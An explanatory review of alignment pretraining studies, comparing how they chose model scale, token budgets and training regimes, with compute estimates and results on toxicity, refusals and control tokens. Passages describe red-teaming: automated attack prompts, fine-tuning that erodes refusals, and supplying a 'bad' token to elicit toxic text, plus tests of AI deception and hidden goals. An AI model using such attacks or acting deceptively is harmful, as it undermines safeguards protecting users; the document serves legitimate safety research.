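# How published alignment pretraining studies chose model scale and training regime

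## Model size, training data and the three ways to run a pretraining experiment

Alignment pretraining is a branch of AI safety research in which researchers change the text a language model learns from early in training, then test whether the finished model behaves better. This usually means that it is better aligned, so it does what its developers and users intend and does not, for example, deceive them or resist shutdown. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) uses the name for the study of how pretraining data shapes a model's dispositions, though experiments of this kind go back at least to 2023.

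Researchers planning a pretraining experiment must decide how large a model to train, how much text to train it on, and whether to start from scratch or from a model that someone else has already trained. The main studies from 2023 to 2026 differ greatly on all three choices, with models ranging from 124 million to about 110 billion parameters. Money is part of the reason, but the choices also affect what conclusions a result can support.

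### The stages of training

A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and its size is usually measured by how many it has. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The parameters start at random values. The model gets a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training program nudges each parameter in whichever direction would have made the true next token more likely. For a document x made of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, this amounts to raising

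log p(x) = Σⱼ log p(xⱼ | x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁)

where each term on the right is the log-probability of one token in view of all the tokens before it. Nothing in the formula separates good text from bad. A model earns the same credit for predicting an insult as for predicting a line of a recipe, so whatever is in the text, the model learns to produce. The product of this stage is a base model, which will continue any passage but is not yet an assistant.

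Many developers now treat the last part of pretraining as a separate stage called midtraining, or annealing in some papers. *ReMiT* (2026) describes two changes that happen together: the text shifts from general web pages to a more selective mixture with extra code, science and reasoning, and the learning rate, which controls the size of each update to the model's weights, drops from a plateau to nearly zero. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey by Mo, Shi and colleagues, adds a third common change, training on longer passages. In the experiments of Tice and colleagues, midtraining used 50 billion tokens after 500 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining. It began with a refreshed learning rate and raised the maximum passage length from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens.

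Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with example conversations for the model to imitate, moves on to pairs of better and worse answers, and often ends with reinforcement learning, where the model produces answers and a scoring system rewards the good ones. These stages use far less text than pretraining. Tice and colleagues post-trained on 2.15 million conversations and then on 270,000 preference pairs. The conversations came to about 4 billion tokens over two passes, under 1% of what their models had already seen. They argue that tendencies a model picks up early may be hard to overwrite later. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) had similarly argued in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* that it may work better to teach good behavior from the start than to let a model learn bad behavior and then try to remove it.

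Researchers can intervene in the pretraining text in three ways. They can filter it by removing documents of a chosen kind. They can add to it, often with synthetic documents written by another language model. Or they can keep the objectionable passages and label them as such, so that the model learns to recognize them and can still avoid producing similar text. Each experiment needs a control model trained the same way except for the change. Many studies then give both models identical post-training, because a difference that disappears at that stage would matter much less in practice.

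### What each regime controls

Training from scratch gives researchers the most control. They start from random parameters and choose every document, so they can test what a model would be like if it had (almost) never read about a subject. Researchers who start from a later point in training can't test this. The drawback is that each version of the data requires a full pretraining run.

Filtering out documents leaves less text to train on unless something replaces them. When Tice and colleagues filtered out discussion of AI, their blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents, and they made up the difference by repeating documents from the remainder. The filtered model and its control both trained on 500 billion tokens, but only 453.5 billion of the filtered model's tokens were unique. Korbak and colleagues handled their filtering in much the same way, with several passes over the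 remaining text. This is sensible, since otherwise the amount of training would differ too, but it means a filtered model differs from its control in repetition as well as content.

The second regime inserts the intervention only in midtraining. The researchers run ordinary pretraining once, save a checkpoint (a copy of the parameters from which training can resume), and start several different midtraining runs from it. They control the midtraining text, the share of it used for the intervention, and the learning rate. They can't change the earlier training data, which is most of the total, or any habits the model has already formed from it. The regime therefore works well for studying the effect of adding text, but poorly for studying the effect of leaving it out. It's also closer to what a company could afford to try repeatedly. Tice and colleagues recommend late insertion partly because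 developers can adjust the method without repeating all of pretraining.

In continued pretraining, the third regime, researchers take a base model that another organization has released and train it further on next-token prediction. They choose the new documents, their number and the learning rate, and inherit everything else. Many developers release a model without its training text, so the researchers often don't know whether the model was already trained on thousands of stories about rogue AI or many transcripts of well-behaved assistants.

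This regime has two further problems. A model trained on a narrow set of documents tends to lose some of its earlier abilities, so researchers mix in replay data, which is ordinary text of the kind it saw before. The additional training can also change behavior regardless of what the documents contain. A copy of the same model trained for just as long on replay data alone, or on neutral documents of similar style, is therefore a better control than the original release. The regime does let researchers use a much more capable model than they could train themselves.

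The vocabulary in this area is somewhat inconsistent. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) says that midtraining has no standard definition, and defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with less data than pretraining and more than post-training. That definition would include continued pretraining, and some 2026 papers do use the word that way. To judge an experiment, readers need to check whether the researchers ran the earlier training themselves and know what was in it.

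### Compute, and how much text a model should get

A standard approximation gives the cost of a training run:

C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and C the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2 operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, which adds 4.

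Training a hypothetical model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text would take 6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰), or about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. For comparison, Tice and colleagues report about 20,000 H100-hours (hours of work by one Nvidia H100 chip) for each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models. The same formula gives about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP for each of those runs, or a little over 10¹⁸ FLOP per H100-hour. At that rate, the hypothetical model would take roughly 105 H100-hours, or about 13 hours on a machine with eight chips.

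The formula omits some of the computation that grows with passage length, as well as post-training, failed runs and the generation of synthetic documents, of which Tice and colleagues produced about 11 billion tokens. It is therefore more useful for comparing designs than for preparing the budget in a grant application.

The example used 20 tokens per parameter because that is roughly the compute-optimal ratio, meaning the split between model size and training data that gives the lowest prediction error for a fixed C. If the model is too large, it is trained on too little text to make use of its size, and if it is too small, it has too few parameters to make use of all the text. Either way, compute is wasted. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the usual figure of roughly 20, which goes back to work by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022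 on a model called Chinchilla. This figure is a rule of thumb, and Korbak and colleagues relied on the same scaling laws when they chose 3.32 billion tokens for a 124-million-parameter model, or about 27 tokens per parameter.

With D = 20N, the formula for training compute becomes C ≈ 120N². Compute therefore grows with the square of model size, and a compute-optimal model ten times larger needs a hundred times as much. This explains much of why academic studies use small models.

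Companies mostly train well past the compute-optimal point. According to *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, recent production systems use hundreds to thousands of tokens per parameter. Once a model is trained, producing each token takes about 2N operations, so a developer with many users saves money by spending more on training to get a smaller model of the same quality. The compute budget in the invented example could also train a 250-million-parameter model on 80 billion tokens, or 320 per parameter. That model would predict text somewhat less well than the 1-billion-parameter model but would need a quarter of the compute to run.

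Compute-optimal training seems well suited to alignment research because the models don't have to serve users. But the models people use are trained on far more text per parameter, and an intervention might affect them differently. Tice and colleagues trained their 6.9-billion-parameter models between these two regimes, at about 80 tokens per parameter.

### What a fixed budget buys

A team with 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, ten times the compute of the invented run, could use all of it on any one row of this table.

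| Plan | Model size | Text | Number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large run from scratch | 3.2 billion | 63 billion tokens | 1 |
| Smaller runs from scratch | 1 billion | 20 billion tokens each | 10 |
| Midtraining runs from one shared checkpoint | 1 billion | 18 billion tokens once, then 2 billion for each model | 91 |
| Continued pretraining of a released model | 7 billion | 1 billion tokens each | 28 |

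A single large run makes sense only if a suitable control already exists, because otherwise there is nothing to compare it with. Tice and colleagues, for example, avoided an extra pretraining run by building their unfiltered baseline on a checkpoint from an earlier project, *Deep Ignorance*.

With ten smaller runs, the team could try ten different data mixtures once each, to learn which kinds of document matter or how many are needed, or it could train two mixtures five times each with different seeds. A seed fixes the random starting values of the parameters and, usually, the order of the text, so two runs that differ only in their seeds will behave somewhat differently. The size of this variation has to be measured, but if the misalignment rate (the share of test scenarios in which a model picks the misaligned option) has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across seeds, the difference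 between two single runs has a standard error of 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points. A measured improvement of 5 points could then easily be luck. With five seeds for each mixture, the standard error falls to 3 × √(2/5), or about 1.9 points, and the same improvement is more likely to be real.

Error bars in published figures don't always show how much results would vary between training runs. Those of Tice and colleagues show how much the same trained model's results vary across eight ways of wording and ordering the test questions. Variation between runs hardly matters when an effect is very large, but it matters a lot when the difference is only a few points.

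The bottom half of the table looks like a bargain, and for many purposes it is. The 91 midtraining runs, though, all descend from one checkpoint and share whatever peculiarities it happened to have. Repeating the last 2 billion tokens with new seeds measures the luck of the last 2 billion tokens only. The 28 continued runs have the same weakness, with the added difficulty that the team can't retrain the released model to find out how typical it was. (A partial remedy is to use several released models from different developers.)

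### What a small model may be unable to show

Training many tiny models is not always useful, because the behavior of interest may not exist in them. A typical test describes a situation to the model, for instance that it is designing its own successor, and offers one aligned and one misaligned action. A model that cannot follow the description will choose roughly at random and score near 50% regardless of its training data. If an intervention fails to change that score, researchers can't learn anything about the intervention from the result. More elaborate behavior, such as hiding a goal from evaluators over several steps, requires a model that can also keep track of what the evaluators know and plan around it.

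Researchers who work with small models can choose tests that suit the models' abilities. Korbak and colleagues measured offensive language, leaks of personal information and badly formatted Python code, all of which a 124-million-parameter model can produce. Tice and colleagues designed their scenario questions not to require advanced capabilities, and put 1 billion tokens of multiple-choice questions into midtraining to familiarize the models with the format. The drawback is that these tests don't closely match the concerns behind them. Choosing the aligned answer in a one-paragraph scenario is weak evidence about what a capable system would do over a long task with real tools.

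Model size may also change how strong an effect is. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier findings that large language models resist forgetting their training data, and that larger ones resist it more. If so, a late intervention that easily redirects a small model might do less to a large one, and the advantage of starting early could grow with scale. This is a guess based on findings about memory, and testing it would require experiments at several model sizes.

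### Where to read the reviews

Peer reviews of these papers are a good source of criticism, but whether the public can see them depends on the conference and the year. ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, has used open review since it began in 2013. It keeps all submissions public under their authors' names, including rejected and withdrawn ones. For its 2027 meeting, it scheduled the release of reviews for November 5, 2026 and final decisions for December 16. NeurIPS began publishing anonymous reviews with accepted papers in 2013 and moved its whole process to the website OpenReview in 2021. That year, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2021*, set out the rule that reviews of accepted papers become public and rejected authors may choose to publish theirs. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook keeps that rule. ICML, the International Conference on Machine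 Learning, introduced public reviews for accepted papers in 2025, also with a choice for rejected authors. In 2026 it continued the practice and added the version of each accepted paper that the reviewers originally saw. The study by Korbak and colleagues appeared at ICML in 2023, before the conference made reviews public.

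## Pretraining with human feedback on 124-million-parameter models

In 2023, Korbak and colleagues compared ordinary pretraining of a small language model with five methods that used a score for how acceptable each piece of training text was. At the time, most alignment work adjusted models after pretraining. The obvious alternative was to remove objectionable text beforehand, but earlier studies had found that heavy filtering made models less capable and could even amplify some social biases. Korbak and colleagues wanted a method that would let a model learn from bad text without reproducing it.

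### Tasks and scorers

"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" calls its approach pretraining with human feedback. The name is slightly misleading, because software did all the scoring, with a separate scorer for each of the three tasks.

Detoxify, an existing classifier trained on online comments labeled by people, scored toxic text. It estimates the probability that each sentence is rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion. Scrubadub detected personal information by matching patterns such as email addresses, phone numbers and social security numbers, and by running a small model that recognizes names. The score was the number of items found per character. For code, a style checker counted violations per character of PEP8, the standard Python style guide.

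These scorers are rough substitutes for human judgment. The name recognizer detects places and organizations as well as people, so a sentence about Paris counts as a leak of personal information. But the scorers are fast, and the study needed to score billions of tokens.

All three tasks use a misalignment score, where higher is worse. The reward R is the negative of this score.

### The standard objective and four alternatives to it

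Standard pretraining raises the log-probability of every document regardless of the scores. Four of the five alternatives change how much the model learns from low-reward text, or whether it is trained on that text.

Filtering drops any document whose average reward is below a threshold t. The authors kept the best-scoring quarter of the documents and trained on it for about four epochs, according to their replies to readers of a summary they posted on an online forum.

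Unlikelihood training keeps everything. Segments (sentences, or lines of code) above the threshold get the usual treatment. For those below it, the objective becomes

α Σⱼ log(1 − p(xⱼ | earlier tokens))

which pushes down the probability of each token that actually appears, with α setting how hard. Most of the words in an insult are perfectly ordinary, and the penalty falls on them too.

Reward-weighted regression multiplies each segment's log-probability by exp(R/β), where R is the segment's reward, so that higher-reward text has more influence on training. On the toxicity task, β was 1 and the reward ranged from −1 to 0, so the weight ranged from 1 for a harmless sentence down to about 0.37 for the most toxic. The model was still learning to imitate toxic sentences, just with less weight on them, which may be why this method did poorly.

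Advantage-weighted regression replaces R in that weight with R − V, where V is the model's estimate of the expected reward at that point in the text. A segment gets extra weight if its reward is higher than V. The model must learn to estimate V alongside its normal training.

### Conditional training

The remaining alternative, conditional training, gave the best overall results. The researchers score each segment and mark its start with a control token, a special symbol added to the model's vocabulary. Segments whose reward reaches the threshold get a "good" token, and all others get a "bad" one. The model then trains on the marked text with the standard objective.

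Take an invented document of two sentences: "The bus was late again. The driver is a worthless idiot." Suppose Detoxify gives them toxicity probabilities of 0.0003 and 0.98. The threshold for this task was a toxicity of 0.00056, so the complaint about the bus gets the good token and the insult gets the bad one. With x¹ and x² as the two sentences, training raises

log p(good) + log p(x¹ | good) + log p(bad | good, x¹) + log p(x² | good, x¹, bad)

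The term log p(x¹ | good) trains the model to predict the text that follows a good token, and log p(x² | good, x¹, bad) trains it to predict insults after a bad one. The model still learns the insult's words and grammar, and whatever the sentence reveals about how people talk about bus drivers, but it associates the insult with the bad token.

To generate text, the researchers supplied the good token at the start and let the model continue. Training also teaches the model to predict the control tokens themselves, so it could produce a bad token midway and continue with the kind of text that follows one. For toxicity and personal information, the researchers prevented this by setting the probability of both tokens to zero during generation. For code, they blocked only the bad token, let the model write a good token before each line, and deleted those tokens from the output.

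According to the authors' forum replies, only about the safest 5% of sentences got the good token, so most of the text marked bad was harmless. The authors also left a random 1% of sentences unmarked, because this slightly improved general ability and barely reduced alignment.

### Model size, data and cost

All the models used the architecture of GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. Each trained on 3.32 billion tokens, the compute-optimal amount for that size. The tokens came from 1.95 million documents in the Pile, a large public collection of text, for the toxicity and personal information tasks, and from 1.5 million Python files on GitHub for the code task.

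The researchers tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for each combination of task and objective. For objectives with their own settings, such as t, α or β, they repeated the tuning for each value they tried. This made the comparison fairer, because shared settings would have put some objectives at a disadvantage. On toxicity, for example, the two weighted methods ended up with batches of 1,024 and the other objectives with batches of 64.

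The authors don't explain why they chose 124 million parameters. Their appendices list learning rates and batch sizes but no hardware, and the only clue is a note thanking New York University's computing center. Cost is a likely reason, though this is an inference. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, one pretraining run took about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which would be roughly two H100-hours at the rate estimated earlier for the 6.9-billion-parameter models of Tice and colleagues. (A small model on the chips of early 2023 would have taken longer.)

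Korbak and colleagues released 18 pretrained models, one for each objective on each task. They also ran each of the five feedback objectives from two later starting points on each task, for another 30 runs. Together, these 48 runs come to about 6.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a little over half the compute needed to train one compute-optimal model with 1 billion parameters. Tuning runs would add to this total. In the doctoral thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), Korbak reports having run most of the experiments, with help from one co-author.

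### Results on alignment and capability

The main test drew 4,096 samples from each model without a prompt and scored them with the same software that had labeled the training data. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after standard training and about 13 times lower, 0.0011, after conditional training. These are averages of the classifier's probabilities, so they don't mean 1.41% of the samples were toxic. The score was still falling when training ended, with no clear sign of leveling off.

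Using Detoxify for both labeling and testing is a weakness, because any kind of offensive text it misses would go unnoticed at both stages. The experiment shows that conditional training is good at improving the scores a given scorer assigns, but not whether people would find the text less offensive by the same factor.

Filtering came first or second on every task and beat conditional training on Python style. However, on code and personal information it reduced general ability more than any other method. Unlikelihood training worked well on toxicity but had little effect on the other tasks. The two weighted methods barely improved on standard training.

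The main measure of general ability was the Kullback–Leibler divergence from GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model. The researchers took samples x that GPT-3 had written and averaged

log [p_GPT-3(x) / p_model(x)]

which is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. For code they used samples from Codex, a programming model. This measure favors standard training, because GPT-3 was itself trained that way. The authors therefore added ordinary benchmarks, including GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks on which they fine-tuned each model before testing it.

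| Objective | What happens to low-reward text | GLUE average, toxicity models | GLUE average, personal-information models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The model imitates it | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional | Gets a bad token | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | Removed | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | Made less probable | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted | Gets less weight | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted | Gets less weight | 58.2 | 70.1 |

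Repeating the fine-tuning three times typically changed these averages by less than a point, so conditional and standard training performed about equally well. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-2 small scored 76.0 and an untrained model scored 53.4. But on HumanEval, a test of writing short working programs, conditional training did worse than standard training, and filtering and both weighted methods matched or beat it.

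The researchers also had InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, write prompts meant to make the models fail. Over ten rounds, they showed it the prompts that had worked best so far. The most effective prompt against the standard model drew replies with an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the conditional model. On personal information, the conditional model again did better on average, but its worst prompt, a list of email addresses, scored 0.058, compared with 0.036 for the standard model's worst. For every feedback method, scores were still rising after the tenth round.

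### Feedback throughout compared with feedback at the end

The most important result for later work concerns when to introduce the feedback objectives. Korbak and colleagues took the standard models at 50% and 90% of the way through pretraining and switched them to these objectives for the remaining tokens, about 1.6 billion and 330 million respectively. They kept the training text in the same order, restarted the learning-rate schedule and retuned each method.

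On all three tasks, no run that introduced feedback late matched conditional training from the start. On personal information, the misalignment score was 0.0013 with feedback throughout, 0.0018 with feedback for the last 1.6 billion tokens and 0.0023 with feedback for the last 330 million. (The paper prints 3.3 billion instead of 330 million, apparently by mistake.) The models with late feedback were also easier to attack. On the same task, one round of attacks brought one of them to a score that the model with feedback throughout reached only after ten rounds.

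Even the shorter late stage used 10% of the training text, which is more than fine-tuning normally uses. The paper cites fine-tuning runs that used between 0.1% and 1.6%.

In their forum summary, Korbak and colleagues proposed that this happens because learning good behavior is easier than forgetting bad behavior, which they called the "fresh start hypothesis." They said they didn't have strong evidence for it, and there are other possible explanations. The late models saw much less marked text, so the amount of feedback changed along with the timing. The late conditional runs also had to learn two new tokens partway through training, and both alignment and general ability dropped noticeably for about the first 100 million tokens, almost a third of the shorter run.

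The late runs also don't test how companies usually do alignment, because they leave out reinforcement learning. The researchers tried it but got worse results than with supervised fine-tuning. Their forum summary said that feedback in pretraining was unlikely to be as sample-efficient as reinforcement learning from human feedback for making a usable assistant, though it might reduce how much reinforcement learning a developer needs.

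The GLUE fine-tuning and the attacks were repeated over several trials, but the paper doesn't report repeating pretraining with new seeds. Chance is very unlikely to explain a 13-fold drop in toxicity. It is a more plausible explanation for the difference between 0.0013 and 0.0018, although the late runs also did worse on the other tasks.

### Reception

Korbak and colleagues presented the paper as a talk at ICML 2023. It has no public reviews, so the easiest place to find reactions is the discussion under the forum summary.

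One reader there wanted to see the same experiment on models with billions of parameters and asked whether the results would change. The authors had trained models of only one size, and they replied that they weren't sure. They thought the method might scale with model size because it had scaled well with the amount of data, but they considered this weak evidence at best. More data gives a model more marked examples to learn from, while a larger model may respond differently to the same examples.

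Another reader thought that labeling an entire corpus and pretraining on it would be expensive, and suggested developing the scorer with cheap fine-tuning runs first. The authors replied that the labels can be reused in every later run. Labeling also adds proportionally less computation when the model being trained is larger. Per parameter, scoring a token takes about a third as much computation as training on it. Detoxify is about as large as GPT-2 small, so labeling the text took perhaps a third as much computation as one training run. With the same scorer and a 6.9-billion-parameter model, labeling would take about 0.6% as much computation as the training run.

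Several readers worried that someone could supply the bad token on purpose. The researchers confirmed that their models tended to write toxic text when given it, and they liked a suggestion to delete the token from the model before release.

### Control tokens in larger models

The earliest follow-up was Google's 2023 technical report on its PaLM 2 models, by Anil and colleagues. According to Korbak, they got good results on toxicity with control tokens in only a fraction of the pretraining data. If so, developers may not need to label all of their data. This is some evidence that control tokens work in large commercial models. But *Dolma* (2024), which presents an open training corpus and reviews what developers disclose about their data, notes that the PaLM 2 report doesn't describe the method in enough detail. Other researchers therefore can't easily check the result or build on it.

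Later studies changed what the tokens stand for. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) inserted a warning tag at random points in unsafe passages only. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web domain in front of it, a label that was already available. Their main aim was efficiency, and they trained models of 600 million to 8 billion parameters, mostly on 160 billion tokens. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with these labels matched an ordinary one trained on 50% more text.

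Gao and colleagues also repeated the toxicity test of Korbak and colleagues, with the same number of samples and the same classifier. Giving the model Wikipedia's web address at the start reduced toxicity several-fold compared with an ordinary model without an address. The model had presumably learned from the documents that Wikipedia was polite, without being told. Models trained only on documents labeled with their web addresses did worse without a label, and on one set of science questions accuracy fell from 42.7% to 28.8%. Gao and colleagues solved this by leaving out the labels for the last 10% of training.

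The most ambitious extension so far is by Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*. They replaced the good and bad tokens with 844 features of the upcoming text, each of which can be marked as present or absent. To find the features they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into more interpretable parts. Their argument for conditioning starts from how an ordinary model predicts the next token:

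p(next | context) = Σ_f p(next | context, f) × p(f | context)

Here f is the kind of text being continued, and p(f | context) is the model's estimate of it. Anyone who writes part of the context can shift this estimate, so a hostile prompt can pull the model into a bad style. Supplying f directly removes the estimate from the prediction. A good token only partly removes it, because the token is in the same stream as the prompt and later text can counteract it. Castillo and colleagues therefore send the features through a separate channel that the text can't alter.

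The larger model has about 3 billion parameters. When it was steered toward a chosen concept and another language model searched for added instructions to cancel the steering, it kept 92% of its original score for expressing the concept. Two versions of Pythia-2.8B, an existing open model, kept 73% and 85% after fine-tuning on the same steered conversations with the control signal in the prompt. Under a stronger attack that adjusts the numerical inputs directly, the larger model kept 81% and Pythia kept 33 to 42%.

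This comparison is roughly similar to the earlier one between early and late feedback, but at 20 times the model size, and its result agrees. The two models also differ in architecture and training data, so the difference can't be attributed to timing alone. The properly matched comparison is at 400 million parameters, where Castillo and colleagues trained ordinary models on the same data as the conditioned model. After the various attacks, the conditioned model scored 1.25 to 1.50 out of 2, and the best ordinary model scored no more than 0.83. These tests measure only whether a model keeps expressing a concept, such as a topic or style, and not toxicity or misaligned choices.

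Labeling also took far more compute than with Detoxify, because a 4-billion-parameter model had to process every segment. Castillo and colleagues labeled 54 billion tokens and repeated them almost ten times to reach 500 billion, which kept labeling to 5 to 10% of their compute. They estimate that labeling enough text for a single pass would have taken about half as much compute as pretraining. Their model did slightly worse than the fine-tuned Pythia on general benchmarks, which they attribute to the repetition.

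## Safety Pretraining: 1.7-billion-parameter models trained from scratch

Korbak and colleagues couldn't say whether their results would hold for models with billions of parameters. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Pratyush Maini and colleagues tried related methods at that scale, training 1.7-billion-parameter models from scratch. These models were about 14 times the size of the earlier ones and were trained on about 180 times as much text. Korbak and colleagues had mostly scored text that base models wrote without a prompt, while Maini and colleagues mainly measured how often models complied with harmful requests, including after post-training.

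"Safety Pretraining" starts from the premise that "alignment is not unlearning." Post-training can teach a model to refuse, but whatever the model absorbed earlier is still in its parameters and may resurface. The researchers therefore changed the pretraining text and released the resulting models as SafeLM.

### Scoring, rewriting and refusals

The first step was to score web pages for harm, from 0 (safe) to 5. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored a sample of FineWeb, a large public collection of web text, and the researchers trained a lightweight classifier on 10,000 labeled examples. They also gave the scoring instructions to Qwen 2.5-7B, an open language model. Each page received the higher of the two scores, which catches more harmful pages but also flags more harmless ones. (Other models they tried were worse. One gave a 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses, citing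 self-harm and radiation.)

Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3 and added context about why the material is sensitive. Twelve prompts produced formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures. One web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynchings were. Rewriting has an advantage over deletion because it mostly preserves the facts. The rewritten collection has more than 100 billion tokens.

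For pages that scored 4 or 5, the researchers generated dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely refuses, gives a reason and sometimes offers an alternative. They replaced "User" and "Assistant" with various names and occupations so that refusals weren't tied to one format. They then had Llama turn the dialogues into articles on the ethics involved, and called these articles moral education data.

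### Harmfulness tags

The last intervention was a special token that marks unsafe text. The researchers inserted it at random positions in unsafe passages, at a rate of 5% of the passage's length, and never in safe text. Korbak and colleagues' conditional training instead placed a token at the start of each segment to label the kind of text that followed. Because the token in Safety Pretraining can appear anywhere in a harmful passage, its predicted probability gives a running estimate of how harmful the text is.

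A procedure called SafeBeam uses that estimate when the model writes. It is a version of beam search, which extends several candidate answers at once and keeps the most probable. For each candidate y, SafeBeam also computes

p(tag | y)

the probability that the next token would be the harmfulness tag. It discards the half of the candidates with the highest values and then chooses among the others in the usual way. This requires extra computation for every token. It also protects only users whose software runs SafeBeam, and anyone who downloads the model can switch to ordinary sampling.

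### Size, token budget and cost

Locuslab's model card, *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*, lists 600 billion training tokens. That is about 350 per parameter, almost 18 times the compute-optimal amount. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, one run took about 6.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. This is roughly 2,500 times the compute of a run by Korbak and colleagues and a little over a quarter of the compute of one of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs by Tice and colleagues.

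The paper's description of its training setup doesn't mention hardware, but a follow-up from the same group used the same architecture and token budget. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports that each run took six to seven days on 32 H100s, or about 4,600 to 5,400 H100-hours. The original study compared eight versions of the model, five with different data mixtures and three with different tag frequencies. If all eight trained on the full 600 billion tokens, pretraining took around 40,000 H100-hours.

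Preparing the data also took a lot of compute. If Qwen read all 600 billion tokens, scoring alone took about 8.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than a training run. Writing 100 billion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model would add at least another quarter of a run's compute. However, the researchers could reuse the prepared data for every version.

Maini and colleagues copied the architecture and training settings of SmolLM2, a series of small open models, to keep their results comparable with other studies. This is the only reason they give for their setup, and it explains the 1.7 billion parameters but not really the 600 billion tokens. There are two possible explanations for the token count, though both are guesses. They describe their classifier as having filtered 600 billion tokens, so they may have trained on all the text they had prepared. They may also have wanted room for the rewritten text,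 since a compute-optimal run of 34 billion tokens would have fit no more than a third of it.

With the same compute, Safety Pretraining could have trained a model of about 7 billion parameters on 143 billion tokens. That model would probably have been more capable, but less like the heavily trained small models that companies release. The study uses only one model size and one token budget, so it can't show whether either choice affected the results.

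### What lowered the attack success rate

The best-known result is a drop in attack success rate from 38.8% to 8.4% (8.3% in one of the paper's charts). The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, taken from four public test sets, that a model complied with.

The models behind these two figures had been instruction-tuned, partly on examples of refusing harmful requests, and then fine-tuned on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The math problems are harmless, but training on them weakened the refusals considerably. Before that step, the standard model complied with 1.6% of harmful requests and the safety-pretrained model with 0.7%. Afterward, the standard model complied with 38.8% and the safety-pretrained model with 23.0%, or 8.3% with SafeBeam. Safety pretraining therefore mainly helped refusals survive further training. The paper calls the safety-pretrained models'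 increase marginal, which is hard to reconcile with a rise from 0.7% to 23.0% under ordinary sampling.

The researchers added the data interventions one at a time and measured each model after the math fine-tuning. The last column averages nine tests of general ability.

| Training data | Attack success rate | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
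| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | not reported |
| Plus moral education | 23.0% | 42.9% |
| Plus tags, with SafeBeam | 8.3% | not reported |

Changing the content of the data lowered the rate by 15.8 points, and the tags and SafeBeam lowered it by another 14.7, so almost half of the improvement depends on a special way of generating text. Rewritten pages lowered the rate by 10.2 points and refusal dialogues by 8.5. Moral education lowered it by less, 2.1 points according to the chart or 5.1 using the 20.0% given in the text, even though the paper credits it with the largest gain.

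Filtering alone made the result worse. Safety Pretraining attributes this to the model never having seen unsafe text and so not learning how to respond to it. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The difference is 5 points, the model card lists a single seed, and the study doesn't appear to have repeated any pretraining run. If results vary by 3 points between seeds, as in the earlier hypothetical example, a 5-point difference could easily be chance. The larger drops further down the table are harder to dismiss as chance.

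The researchers also tested whether they could introduce the tags only at instruction tuning. After the math fine-tuning, a model with tags in pretraining complied with about 8% of requests, compared with about 30% for a standard model trained with tags only during instruction tuning. They took this as evidence for introducing the tags early. However, the 8% seems to come from the full SafeLM recipe, which also includes rewritten pages and refusals. If so, the two models differed in much more than the timing of the tags. A fairer control would have been pretrained on the same rewritten data without tags.

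General ability hardly changed on average, but even after 600 billion training tokens, these 1.7-billion-parameter models scored too low on some tests for a loss to show. Scores on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, ranged from 27.1% to 28.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. On a commonsense test with five options, they were around 20%, which is chance. On GSM8K, accuracy was 7.0% with raw data and 4.7% with refusals and moral education added.

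### When to introduce the interventions

*Safety Pretraining* applied its interventions from the first token. Sam and colleagues kept the same model size, 600-billion-token budget and modified data, and varied only when the interventions started. They trained models on pages the classifier rated safe, then added the rewritten text and refusals after 0%, 20% or 60% of training (0, 120 or 360 billion tokens). A fourth setting, labeled 100%, used only the filtered pages throughout. They tried the interventions with and without tags, which implies seven models and roughly 35,000 H100-hours.

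This experiment requires control over the whole training run. Researchers who continue training a released model can add safety data at the end, but they can't test what would have happened if it had been introduced after the first 120 billion tokens, or if the model had been trained only on safe text until then. Saved checkpoints help less than they do in midtraining experiments. The delayed runs could share their initial training on safe text, but judging by the token counts, this would save less than a quarter of the compute, because most of the training comes after the runs diverge.

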